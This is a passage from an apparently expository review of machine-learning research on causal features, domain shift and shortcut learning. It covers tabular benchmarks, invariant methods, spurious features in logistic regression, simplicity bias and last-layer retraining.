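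The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differs a great deal between the training schools and the new ones. A model trained on few examples of a skill estimates its difficulty poorly, and pupils at a new school may practise that skill often. If so, using the skill as a feature could worsen predictions at new schools even if the relation between skill and success is the same everywhere, because the model never learned that relation properly.

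Another reason the task is a poor test of causal features is that the target's supposed causes include part of its definition. The tutor marks a problem as wrong whenever a pupil asks for a hint, and Nastl and Hardt class the pupil's first action as a causal feature.

### Causal algorithms did no better

Eight tasks had several training domains, so Nastl and Hardt could test five causal methods on them: IRM, a variant called IB-IRM, REx, CausIRL and AND-Mask. None outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of these tasks. Their accuracy was mostly between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and that of ordinary models trained on the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation similar to the hand-picked causes, or may simply predict poorly.

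Results from Reddy and colleagues support the second explanation, at least for IRM. They tuned IRM on five tasks and ran it five times on each. For income, its accuracy was 67.91% in the training domain and 60.20% in the new one in every run, a drop of 7.71 points, which is exactly what Nastl and Hardt report for always giving the more common answer. The food-stamp figures also match, with a drop of 2.90 points. For diabetes, IRM's average accuracy was 42.54%, which is what one gets if two of the five runs answer "no" for everyone and three answer "yes". The reported spread and the accuracy in the new domain fit this pattern too. Because training failed in these runs, we can't use them to judge how well a stable relation would have predicted the target.

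Earlier studies also found weak results for methods of this kind. According to Nastl and Hardt, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that no method designed for new domains systematically beat ordinary training on images, and Gardner and colleagues found much the same on tabular data.

Causal discovery algorithms did not help either. The PC algorithm returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14 and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. In all six cases, the arguably causal features did better than the features the algorithm selected. Nastl and Hardt also tried a newer algorithm called DAS, which found only one cause of unemployment, being born in South Dakota. They ran it on 1,000 records per task because the full data would have needed about 3 tebibytes of memory.

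In four of the six tasks (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), invariant causal prediction found no set of features with the same relation to the target in every training domain. If the data had included all the direct causes, and these had worked the same way in every domain, the set of those causes should normally have passed the algorithm's test. This suggests that the conditions for the causal argument don't hold in these tasks. It is not proof, because with large samples the test also rejects sets for differences between domains that are too small to matter for prediction, and the income test used about 121,000 records.

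### Did the test have stable causes to work with?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that the features Nastl and Hardt call causal were the least stable. They examined plots of how much each feature shifts in the income, public coverage and voting tasks, where models using only the causal features had done especially badly. Place of birth and race shift a lot in the income task, as do age, difficulty seeing and personal income in the public coverage task. Many non-causal features hardly shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were wrongly sorted into causal and non-causal or that there are hidden confounders. They think the models with all the features did better because they could use stable non-causal ones.

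The plots are weak evidence for this. They use the *TableShift* distance for concept shift, which doesn't use the target's values in the new domain. It mostly reflects how much the feature's own distribution differs between domains, and causal theory sets no limit on that. For example, people in New England were born in different places from people in other regions, but this doesn't mean that birthplace affects income differently there. The distances also seem to depend on the features' units. They reach about 200 million in the poverty task, where some features are dollar amounts, but only about 3 in the task on lead in children's blood.

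A better reason for the same conclusion is that, in several tasks, the variable that separates the domains is itself a cause of the target and is missing from the features. In the hypertension task, the training data cover people of normal weight or less, and the test data cover overweight people. Excess weight raises blood pressure, but none of the 18 features records weight. The unemployment task separates people by education, which affects their chances of finding work and is also missing from the features. In such tasks, moving to the new domain changes the target directly, and the theorem in favour of causal features excludes this kind of change.

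Nastl and Hardt agree that their data probably violate the theorem's assumptions, and they regard this as their main point. They accept the theorem but dispute that its assumptions are realistic for tables like these. They argue that anyone who recommends causal methods should now supply real datasets on which the methods succeed. This is a fair demand of someone who recommends the methods for ordinary survey or hospital data. But the 16 tasks can't show what would happen with a complete set of direct causes, since probably none of them has one.

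### Are the causal groups too small?

Half of the tasks have five causal features or fewer. For predicting deaths in hospital, only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight count as causal, out of 7,491 features. These five contain no information about a patient's illness, so a model restricted to them predicts survival for almost everyone. The data also included blood pressure and oxygen levels, but these were left out because it was not certain enough that they were causes, so the model's poor accuracy doesn't show that causes predict badly.

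Nastl and Hardt introduced the arguably causal group to deal with this problem, but models restricted to it never did significantly better than models with all the features either. In many tasks, this group is almost the same as the full set. It has 39 of the 40 features for sepsis, 42 of 46 for readmission and 25 of 28 for food stamps, so similar results are unsurprising. The comparison is more informative for college completion and the two intensive-care tasks, where the arguably causal group leaves out more than two thirds of the features. The models with all the features did at least as well in those tasks too.

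### Are the shifts too mild?

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate what would have to change for causal features to win. In their simulation, the target is

y = ax + s · bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a group of features they call non-causal, b gives the weights of these features, and the noise has a variance of 1. In training, s = 1. If s is also 1 in the new domain, a regression on all the features does better than one on x alone. If s is −1, so that the relation with r reverses, the regression on x alone does better.

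One can work out where the crossing point lies. Suppose that x and r are independent with an average of zero, and write B for the variance of bᵀr. With plenty of training data, the expected squared error in the new domain is

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B
x only: 1 + s²B.

The regression on x alone therefore does better only when s is below ½, that is, when the relation with r has lost more than half its strength. At s = −1, the error is 1 + 4B for the regression that also uses r and 1 + B for the regression on x alone.

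The simulation doesn't depend on r being non-causal. If the equation describes how the target arises, r is a cause whose effect differs between domains. A model should therefore drop a feature whose relation to the target changes enough, whether or not the feature is a cause.

Machlanski and colleagues also cite a 2024 workshop paper in which Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo argue that benchmarks rarely contain spurious correlations that reverse in the test domain, so causal methods rarely have an advantage on them. Nastl and Hardt's experiments fit this description. If a feature's relation to the target had reversed, leaving the feature out should have raised accuracy, and many of the 500 random subsets would have left it out. Only the maths-tutor task had subsets that did better, and the feature whose omission helped was a cause. This check could miss a mild reversal, because random subsets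 also leave out useful features.

A non-causal feature can do harm without a full reversal, as the crossing point at s = ½ shows. In the scanner example, too, the portable scanner began to do harm while it was still a useful sign for anyone who knew the new rate.

Gardner and colleagues chose the tasks for their large drops in accuracy, so the shifts should be larger than usual. If even these tasks have no features whose relation to the target reverses, such features are probably uncommon in data of this type. That conclusion does not extend to settings where people have a reason to change a feature, such as credit scoring, or to images, where a background can change completely.

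Nastl and Hardt's simulations support the same conclusion. Causal features did best only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

### Accuracy can hide a change in the probabilities

Nastl and Hardt suggest that their findings may arise because domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. They argue that the rule that makes the fewest mistakes in one domain would then also make the fewest in the others, so it makes sense to find the best rule using all the features.

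This is true if the populations differ only in how common each feature value is, as in covariate shift, but not in general. In the earlier example of a disease that became more common, both populations contained the same kinds of people, but the best guess for someone with the symptom changed from "no" to "yes".

The argument is more plausible when P(Y | X) changes only slightly, because the best guess stays the same as long as the probability stays on the same side of 50%. If a person's risk of diabetes is 10% in one group and 25% in another, the best guess is "no" in both.

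Nastl and Hardt compared models on accuracy and balanced accuracy, but not log loss. A non-causal feature that made the predicted probabilities worse without changing the yes-or-no answers would not have affected their results, so their findings are most relevant to people who need only the answers. A hospital or an insurer that acts on the estimated risk would need to repeat the comparison with log loss.

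### Cases in which causal knowledge is said to help

Nastl and Hardt describe two medical examples that others have used to argue for causal models. In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on the records would classify patients with asthma as low-risk, so they could be sent home without this treatment.

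Restricting the model to causal features would not prevent this mistake. Asthma does affect the risk of dying from pneumonia, so it would stay in the model. Suppose that pneumonia would kill 15% of asthma patients at home but kills only 3% of them in intensive care. The hospital records contain only the second figure, and the model can't work out the first from them, whichever patient characteristics it uses. The model needs to estimate the risk under a given treatment, which is how Schulam and Saria use the example. Causal knowledge is essential here for deciding what the model should estimate, rather than which features it should use. The example also doesn't compare models' accuracy for patients treated at home.

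In the other example, Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw columns became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts defined by experts, which combined different measurements of the same bodily quantity, remained accurate.

Nastl and Hardt say that this could count in favour of causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. But the comparison does not separate causes from non-causes. Combining the columns keeps a heart rate recognisable after the new system renames it, which would help just as much if the quantity were an effect of the patient's illness.

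*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) covers a larger set of hospitals, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. It applies anchor regression, which only reduces the weight on unstable relations, and a new version based on boosted trees. The anchor methods improved predictions notably, especially for the hospitals that differed most from the training data. An earlier study in a similar setting had found little benefit from many other methods for new domains.

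This is the most encouraging of the real-data results, because the gains appear under the largest shifts, as causal theory predicts. But anchor regression keeps all the features, so the study supports penalizing unstable relations rather than restricting models to causal features.

The study also describes how the best approach depends on the number of patients available from the new hospital. With very few, it is best to use only other hospitals' data. With more, refitting a model from elsewhere works best, and with enough local data, the other hospitals' records add nothing. Protection against an unknown shift is therefore most useful to a hospital with hardly any data of its own.

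*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying et al., 2026) uses causal knowledge to build new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns. An algorithm first estimates a causal graph from the data, assuming linear relations and no hidden confounders, and then sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. A second program searches for useful combinations of columns, with a bonus for those that use the causes.

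On US census data, CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-domain performance across three shifts, one from earlier to later years and two from California to other states. A similar system without causal guidance did worse than the original features in two of the three shifts. This shows that building features from correlations alone can hurt performance, but it is little evidence about the effect of dropping non-causal features, since CAFE keeps them and can build on them. The two systems also differ in how they search for combinations of features.

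In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Malarkkan and colleagues grouped the columns by correlation instead of by the causal graph and left the rest of CAFE unchanged. Performance fell by 8% on a dataset about white wine and by 3% on one about house prices in Boston. But the test records came from the same population as the training records, so the comparison measures how well the causal groups guide the search for features, not how well those features work in a new domain.

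## Why trained models prefer shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks, whose test data resemble the training data, but fails under other conditions. In the paper's example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere.

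At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The data don't show which rule the designers intended. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used position, so the choice of rule depends on the model as well as the data.

### Two reasons to use a spurious feature

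A model may use a spurious feature because the feature is informative. In the hospital example, the portable scanner adds 0.300 bits of information about the disease beyond what dust work provides, so any method that minimizes the training loss will use the scanner.

A model may also rely on a spurious feature more than its information warrants. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so the best predictor ignores the background, yet networks trained on these images use the background heavily. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that most explanations of shortcut learning cover only shortcuts that add information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Excess reliance must be explained by how models learn, so a spurious feature's unique information cannot fully predict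 how much a model will rely on it.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which they could vary the two separately. Each case has a core value and a shortcut value. The core value's sign matches the label in 90% of cases, and the shortcut value's sign matches it in 50% to 90%.

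To vary availability, they embedded both values in an input of 100 numbers. They multiplied each value by its own random direction and by an amplification factor, so a larger factor makes that value account for more of the variation in the input. They also varied what they call nesting, by passing a value through layers of a random network that the model has to undo.

Even an optimal classifier may use the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues compared each model's reliance on it with that of the optimal classifier, which is easy to calculate for these data. For example, when the shortcut is 85% predictive, the optimal classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. The researchers scored each model on a grid of 900 test points, where a model scores 1 if it follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core value. A model's shortcut bias is its score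 minus the optimal classifier's score.

When the two values were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive value. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The result also held for images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a larger shape counts as more available. On Waterbirds, a standard image network was far more sensitive to how well the background predicted the label than an optimal classifier would be. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background.

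Hermann and colleagues also prove, using an approximation for very wide networks, that nonlinear networks are biased towards available features and linear networks are not. The linear result is weaker than it seems, because the proof measures bias by how much the shape of the prediction function changes when a feature is rescaled, and in their approximation a linear network has only one possible shape. That shape already favours the amplified feature, because the weight on each value is proportional to the square of its amplification. The approximation also assumes almost no noise in the features, so the low bias of linear models in the experiments may depend on the noise in those data, as a simpler model shows.

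### A head start in logistic regression

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature takes the values ±1 and matches the label's sign in 90% of cases, while a spurious feature takes the values ±3 and matches it in 80%. The two features are independent given the label. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which estimates the log-odds that y = +1. Training starts with both weights at zero.

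At that point the model gives every case a probability of 50%. For a feature of scale a that agrees with the label in a share p of cases, gradient descent on the log loss (in nats) raises the weight at the rate

½ E[y x] = a(2p − 1)/2.

The feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its scale a, so the contribution grows at the rate

a²(2p − 1)/2.

At the start of training, the core feature's contribution to the model's output grows at a rate of 0.4, and the spurious feature's grows at 2.7, almost seven times as fast, even though the spurious feature is less predictive. The rate contains two factors of a, the size of the input. One comes from the gradient, which is larger for a larger input, and the other comes from multiplying the weight by the input again.

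The next table shows the contributions over time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The last column gives accuracy in a new domain where the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 20% of cases.

| Stage | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Accuracy in training domain | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 80% | 20% |
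| Time 6.6 | 1.13 | 1.13 | Changing from 80% to 90% | Changing from 20% to 90% |
| Optimum | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 90% |

The spurious feature also slows down learning of the core feature. By time 1, the core contribution's growth rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.23, because the spurious feature already helps the model get many cases right, and those cases now have smaller gradients.

The head start eventually disappears because the labels are noisy. Neither feature is always right, so each has a best finite weight. At the optimum, each contribution equals the feature's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the scale a, so a feature that is three times as large gets a third of the weight.

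The optimal model still uses the spurious feature as much as its information warrants, which hurts its predictions in the new domain. Its accuracy there is 90%, but its log-loss gain is only 0.16 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for a model that uses only the core feature.

Rescaling every column in a table to the same variance removes this advantage. The initial rates are then 0.4 and 0.3. Scale doesn't affect tree models such as XGBoost, because they only compare values with thresholds. The features in an image can't be rescaled this way, because nobody knows in advance which combination of pixels makes up each one.

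### When the head start lasts

If training stops early, at time 1, the model follows the spurious feature whenever the two features disagree. Here, accuracy on held-out data from the training domain rises from 80% to 90% with further training, which is a reason to train for longer. Held-out accuracy is less useful for deciding when to stop if the core feature adds little to accuracy in that domain.

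Many methods add a penalty on the weights to the loss, such as (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights). This favours large features, which can make the same contribution with smaller weights. With λ = 0.5, the penalised loss is lowest when the core feature contributes 0.43 and the spurious feature contributes 0.92, however long training lasts. The spurious feature dominates whenever λ is above about 0.11. As λ becomes very large, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution approaches 6.75, its value at the start of training.

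Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse penalties in linear regression with many inputs. In their setting, the label depends only on the core inputs and noise. They measure a model's reliance on the spurious inputs by replacing the core inputs with those of an unrelated case, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero on average without a penalty and positive with one. Under some conditions, including plentiful data, the penalty with the lowest loss in the training domain lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the reliance. Tuning the penalty on data from the training domain therefore selects a model that relies somewhat on the spurious inputs.

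They also offer a possible reason why nonlinear networks are more biased than linear models. They prove that a very wide network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, trained without a penalty, makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression trained with one. The implied penalty grows with the ratio of inputs to training examples and with how strongly nonlinear the units are. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, it is about 0.05 for a common type of unit (tanh) and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. The tanh network relied on the spurious inputs, while the nearly linear network hardly did. Real networks also train their first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them directly.

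If the core feature is always right, the data are separable, so the training loss can approach zero as the weights grow without limit. If the spurious feature is right in 80% of cases, its contribution settles at ½ ln 4, or 0.69, while the core contribution keeps growing, so the spurious feature gradually stops mattering. This depends on the training data containing cases where the two features disagree. Without such cases, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that classify everything correctly by a given margin, and the spurious contribution ends up nine times as large as the core one.

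A model may also memorise the cases in which the features disagree, which has almost the same effect as removing those cases from the training data. Puli and colleagues showed this with 1,000 training cases and 300 features. One feature equalled the label, another was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and the other 298 were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, a logistic regression classified every training case correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the large feature agreed with the label in 10% of cases.

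The margin of a case is the model's score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. On separable data, logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1. A model that uses only the large feature can keep its weights small, but it misclassifies about 100 of the 1,000 cases. It can memorise these exceptions by giving each noise feature a weight equal to the sum, over the misclassified cases, of the feature's value times the label. With d noise features, this raises the margin of each memorised case in proportion to d, but changes the margins of other cases only in proportion to √d. When there are many noise features, memorising a few exceptions can therefore require smaller weights than using the perfect feature.

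Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut is large enough, even if there are more cases than features. They also prove that, when there are more cases than features, a linear classifier with the same margin on every case must use only the perfect feature. They therefore designed loss functions that rise again once a margin becomes too large. These loss functions reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks, without needing labels to show which cases contained the shortcut.

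### Simplicity bias

An earlier explanation is based on how complex the features are. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A feature that is positive for one label and negative for the other needs only one threshold, while a feature whose values alternate between the labels in seven bands needs six.

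To find out what a trained network uses, researchers shuffled one or more features across the test cases, breaking their relation to the label, and left the rest unchanged. In data with one simple feature and many complex ones, all perfectly predictive, shuffling the simple feature reduced networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, like those in Dominoes, four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digits to rely on.

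Networks can also rely only on the simple feature when it is less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and kept complex features that were always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with the noisy simple feature as well reached only about 95% on test data, and shuffling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not solve this. The networks classified 98.4% to 99.9% of the training cases correctly, so they must have memorised most of the cases where the simple feature was wrong, much like the logistic regression of Puli and colleagues.

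Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one slightly more complex feature. But their definition of "simple" doesn't cover everything that makes a feature available. The features ±1 and ±3 in the logistic regression are equally simple, yet early in training the model relies much more on the larger one.

### How fast networks learn each feature

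More recent theory follows the two kinds of feature through training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition very similar to the one in logistic regression. In an approximation for wide networks, with a core feature that is always right, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

(spurious strength) × (2α − 1) > core strength,

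where α is the share of training cases in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In Waterbirds α is 95%, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. The paper deliberately leaves "strength" undefined, so the condition can't predict in advance which feature a network will learn first on a new dataset.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a harder core feature. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, as in the example of the two coins. A third input agrees with the label in most cases. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh data at every step.

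The weight on the third input, the spurious feature, grows exponentially almost from the start. The combination of the first two, the core feature, starts much smaller and also grows. Once the network confidently classifies the majority cases correctly, they provide very little gradient, and the core feature nearly stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after enough training to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent, the network is right on almost all majority cases and wrong on almost all minority cases. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

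With a fixed minority share, the network can recover. In simulations with a large enough minority, the weight on the spurious input rose and then fell, and some units learned the core feature after about 500 steps. Other units kept the spurious one. For an idealised single unit, the time at which the core feature overtakes the spurious one is

ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

where λ is the minority share and s is the core feature's initial strength. With s = 0.01, this time is 13 for a minority of 10%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. Rare exceptions can therefore delay the core feature for so long that training normally ends first.

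The choice of optimiser also affects how much a model relies on shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of cases, with Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial data with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, Adam learned more of the core feature and less of the spurious one. One possible reason is that Adam's first steps are about the same size for every weight. In the logistic regression, this means the spurious contribution initially grows 3 times as fast as the core one, instead of 6.75 times.

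### Where the accounts disagree

Explanations differ on whether excess reliance on the shortcut is temporary. In the work on learning speed, a network with enough minority cases eventually learns the core feature, but in the maximum-margin account, more training doesn't help. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar used fresh data at every step, whereas Puli and colleagues reused the same 1,000 cases, which made memorising possible. If Puli and colleagues' logistic regression had unlimited fresh data, the noise features would be useless to it. The shortcut's contribution would settle at ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, and the core feature's contribution would eventually exceed it.

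An experiment could test whether the same is true of deep networks. It would generate images with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature, then train one network on new images at every step and another on a fixed set for the same number of steps. If only the network trained on the fixed set keeps relying on the spurious feature, memorising is the main cause. If both do, the core feature is too hard to find once the network has learned the spurious one.

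The accounts also disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues argue that networks end up with small margins because they ignore the complex features, while Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for shortcuts to the tendency to maximise margins. They disagree partly because they define "margin" differently. Shah and colleagues mean the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, while Puli and colleagues mean the score relative to the size of the weights. The two are equivalent for a linear model but not for a deep network.

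The data with a noisy simple feature and perfect complex features would be a good test of whether the usual loss causes simplicity bias. The simple feature alone can't give every case the same margin, but the complex features can. If networks switch to the complex features when trained with a loss that favours equal margins, the usual loss was causing them to rely on the simple one. If they still use the simple feature, changing the loss is not enough to overcome simplicity bias.

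Finally, researchers have reached different conclusions about how randomness in training affects shortcut use. Li and colleagues conclude from their theory that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while small batches favour core features. On Colored-MNIST, they found less shortcut bias with smaller batches, and more when they added noise to the images. Their theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, so it doesn't explain how a network finds the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar conclude that SGD favours the shortcut, but their result requires very large batches, so the two theories need not conflict.

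The evidence on learning rates is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which large learning rates lead models to learn simple patterns shared by many examples, which would seem to favour shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make models rely less on shortcuts. In one of its experiments on Colored MNIST, individual units increasingly used colour, the spurious feature, until a single large update reversed this, presumably because the network had misclassified examples whose colour and label disagreed.

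Some of this disagreement may come from comparing networks at different stages of training, since a network with a large learning rate gets further in the same number of steps. A fairer experiment would vary batch size and learning rate separately, train every network to the same loss, and, as Hermann and colleagues did, measure how much each network relies on each feature compared with an optimal classifier.

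## Evidence that models rely on spurious features

A model relies on a spurious feature if changing only that feature would change its predictions. Researchers test for this mainly by comparing accuracy between groups of cases, altering the spurious part of an input, removing a group of features, or examining the model's internal activations. The tests can give different results for the same model, because a network may contain information that hardly affects its predictions.

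### What each test can show

Worst-group accuracy is the simplest test. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. A network could show such a gap without using the background if the birds in one group were harder to recognise. That can't explain most of the gap here, because worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when they trained a network on data in which the background matched the bird only half the time.

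Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, propose a related test for data in which the label and the spurious feature both affect the image but not each other. If the label's base rate stays fixed, a model that ignores the spurious feature has the same expected loss however strongly the feature and label are correlated, so a difference in expected loss shows that the model relies on the feature. To simulate data without the correlation, one can weight each case by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is the label and v is the spurious feature. In the Waterbirds training set, each waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and each landbird on land 0.78. The 56 waterbirds on land would then carry 17% of the total weight, which makes the estimate noisy.

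A more direct test alters the spurious part of the input. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. In one experiment they made the words "the" and "a" in product reviews carry a planted signal, for example by writing "thexxxxx". They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the review score. Since they controlled the signal, they could reverse it in each review and count how often the prediction flipped. With their best training penalty, it flipped for 1.4% of reviews.

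Natural factors, such as a review's sentiment, are harder to alter without changing anything else, so Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives, which changes only part of the sentiment. They also derived signs of invariance that one can check without altering any text. Suppose half of all film reviews are favourable, and 80% of the favourable ones but only 20% of the others are about comedies. A model that ignores genre predicts "favourable" for 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. It therefore predicts "favourable" for 74% of comedies and 26% of other films. This difference is not evidence that the model relies on genre, because among reviews with the same rating, it predicts "favourable" equally often for comedies and other films.

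When the label causes the text, as here, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z given the label. When the text causes the label and a hidden confounder links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. A model can meet either condition without being invariant, since changes in individual predictions may cancel out. In one experiment, using the wrong condition as a training penalty made BERT more sensitive to the swapped adjectives.

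Shuffling a column across the test cases shows whether a trained model uses it, while retraining without the column shows whether other features can replace it. If two columns are identical, shuffling one may make the model perform much worse, even though a model retrained without it would perform just as well. Blanking out part of an image is also risky, because the network may associate the blank with a particular class. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network could treat the blacked-out top half of a Dominoes image as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

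The fourth test is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a feature from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the feature in a readable form, but the network's own predictions may not depend on it.

### Encoding a feature and using it

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether a network that misclassifies waterbirds in front of land has failed to learn what waterbirds look like. They trained networks on several versions of the data, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of the birds against a plain grey background.

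| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training images never showed a bird in front of the wrong background, and the network misclassified most images in the worst group. Yet it classified the same kinds of bird almost perfectly when the background was removed.

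A network can detect a waterbird's features and still misclassify the image, because its final layer adds up evidence from different features. Suppose the bird contributes +2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". Halving the background's weight would change the total to +0.5 and correct the classification without changing the features.

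Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's last layer and leaving the rest unchanged. They fitted the new layer, which amounts to a logistic regression on the network's features, to held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. The next table gives percent accuracy on four datasets, with the average weighted by how common each group was in training.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
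|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Sex | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training case, reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% accuracy in the worst groups. Retraining one layer did about as well and needed group labels only for a small validation set. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) later found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from Group DRO.

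The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. But a similar result held on Dominoes without pretraining. When the spurious digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group, yet a probe could still recover the core feature from their activations if that feature was another digit or a piece of clothing. Under the same condition, the probe did much worse if the core feature was a car or truck, so a network can sometimes fail to learn a hard feature properly. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the probe recovered even this feature well.

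These results qualify the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues reported. Their shuffling test showed that networks ignored the complex features when making predictions, but the networks may still have represented those features internally.

### The limits of retraining the last layer

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why by varying the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced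 than the data used in the first stage.

The earlier gains also depended on balance, but its source was less obvious. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues retrained on part of the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Another method retrains on imbalanced data but gives more weight to cases the first model got wrong, which come disproportionately from the minority groups. Retraining therefore removes a shortcut only if the data or weights make the shortcut less useful.

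Hill and colleagues first suspected that retraining works by moving the last layer towards the maximum-margin solution. But the retrained layer had still not reached that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy. These results show that a theory about the end of training may explain little about networks trained for ordinary lengths of time. They don't refute the maximum-margin explanation of shortcuts, which concerns the original training.

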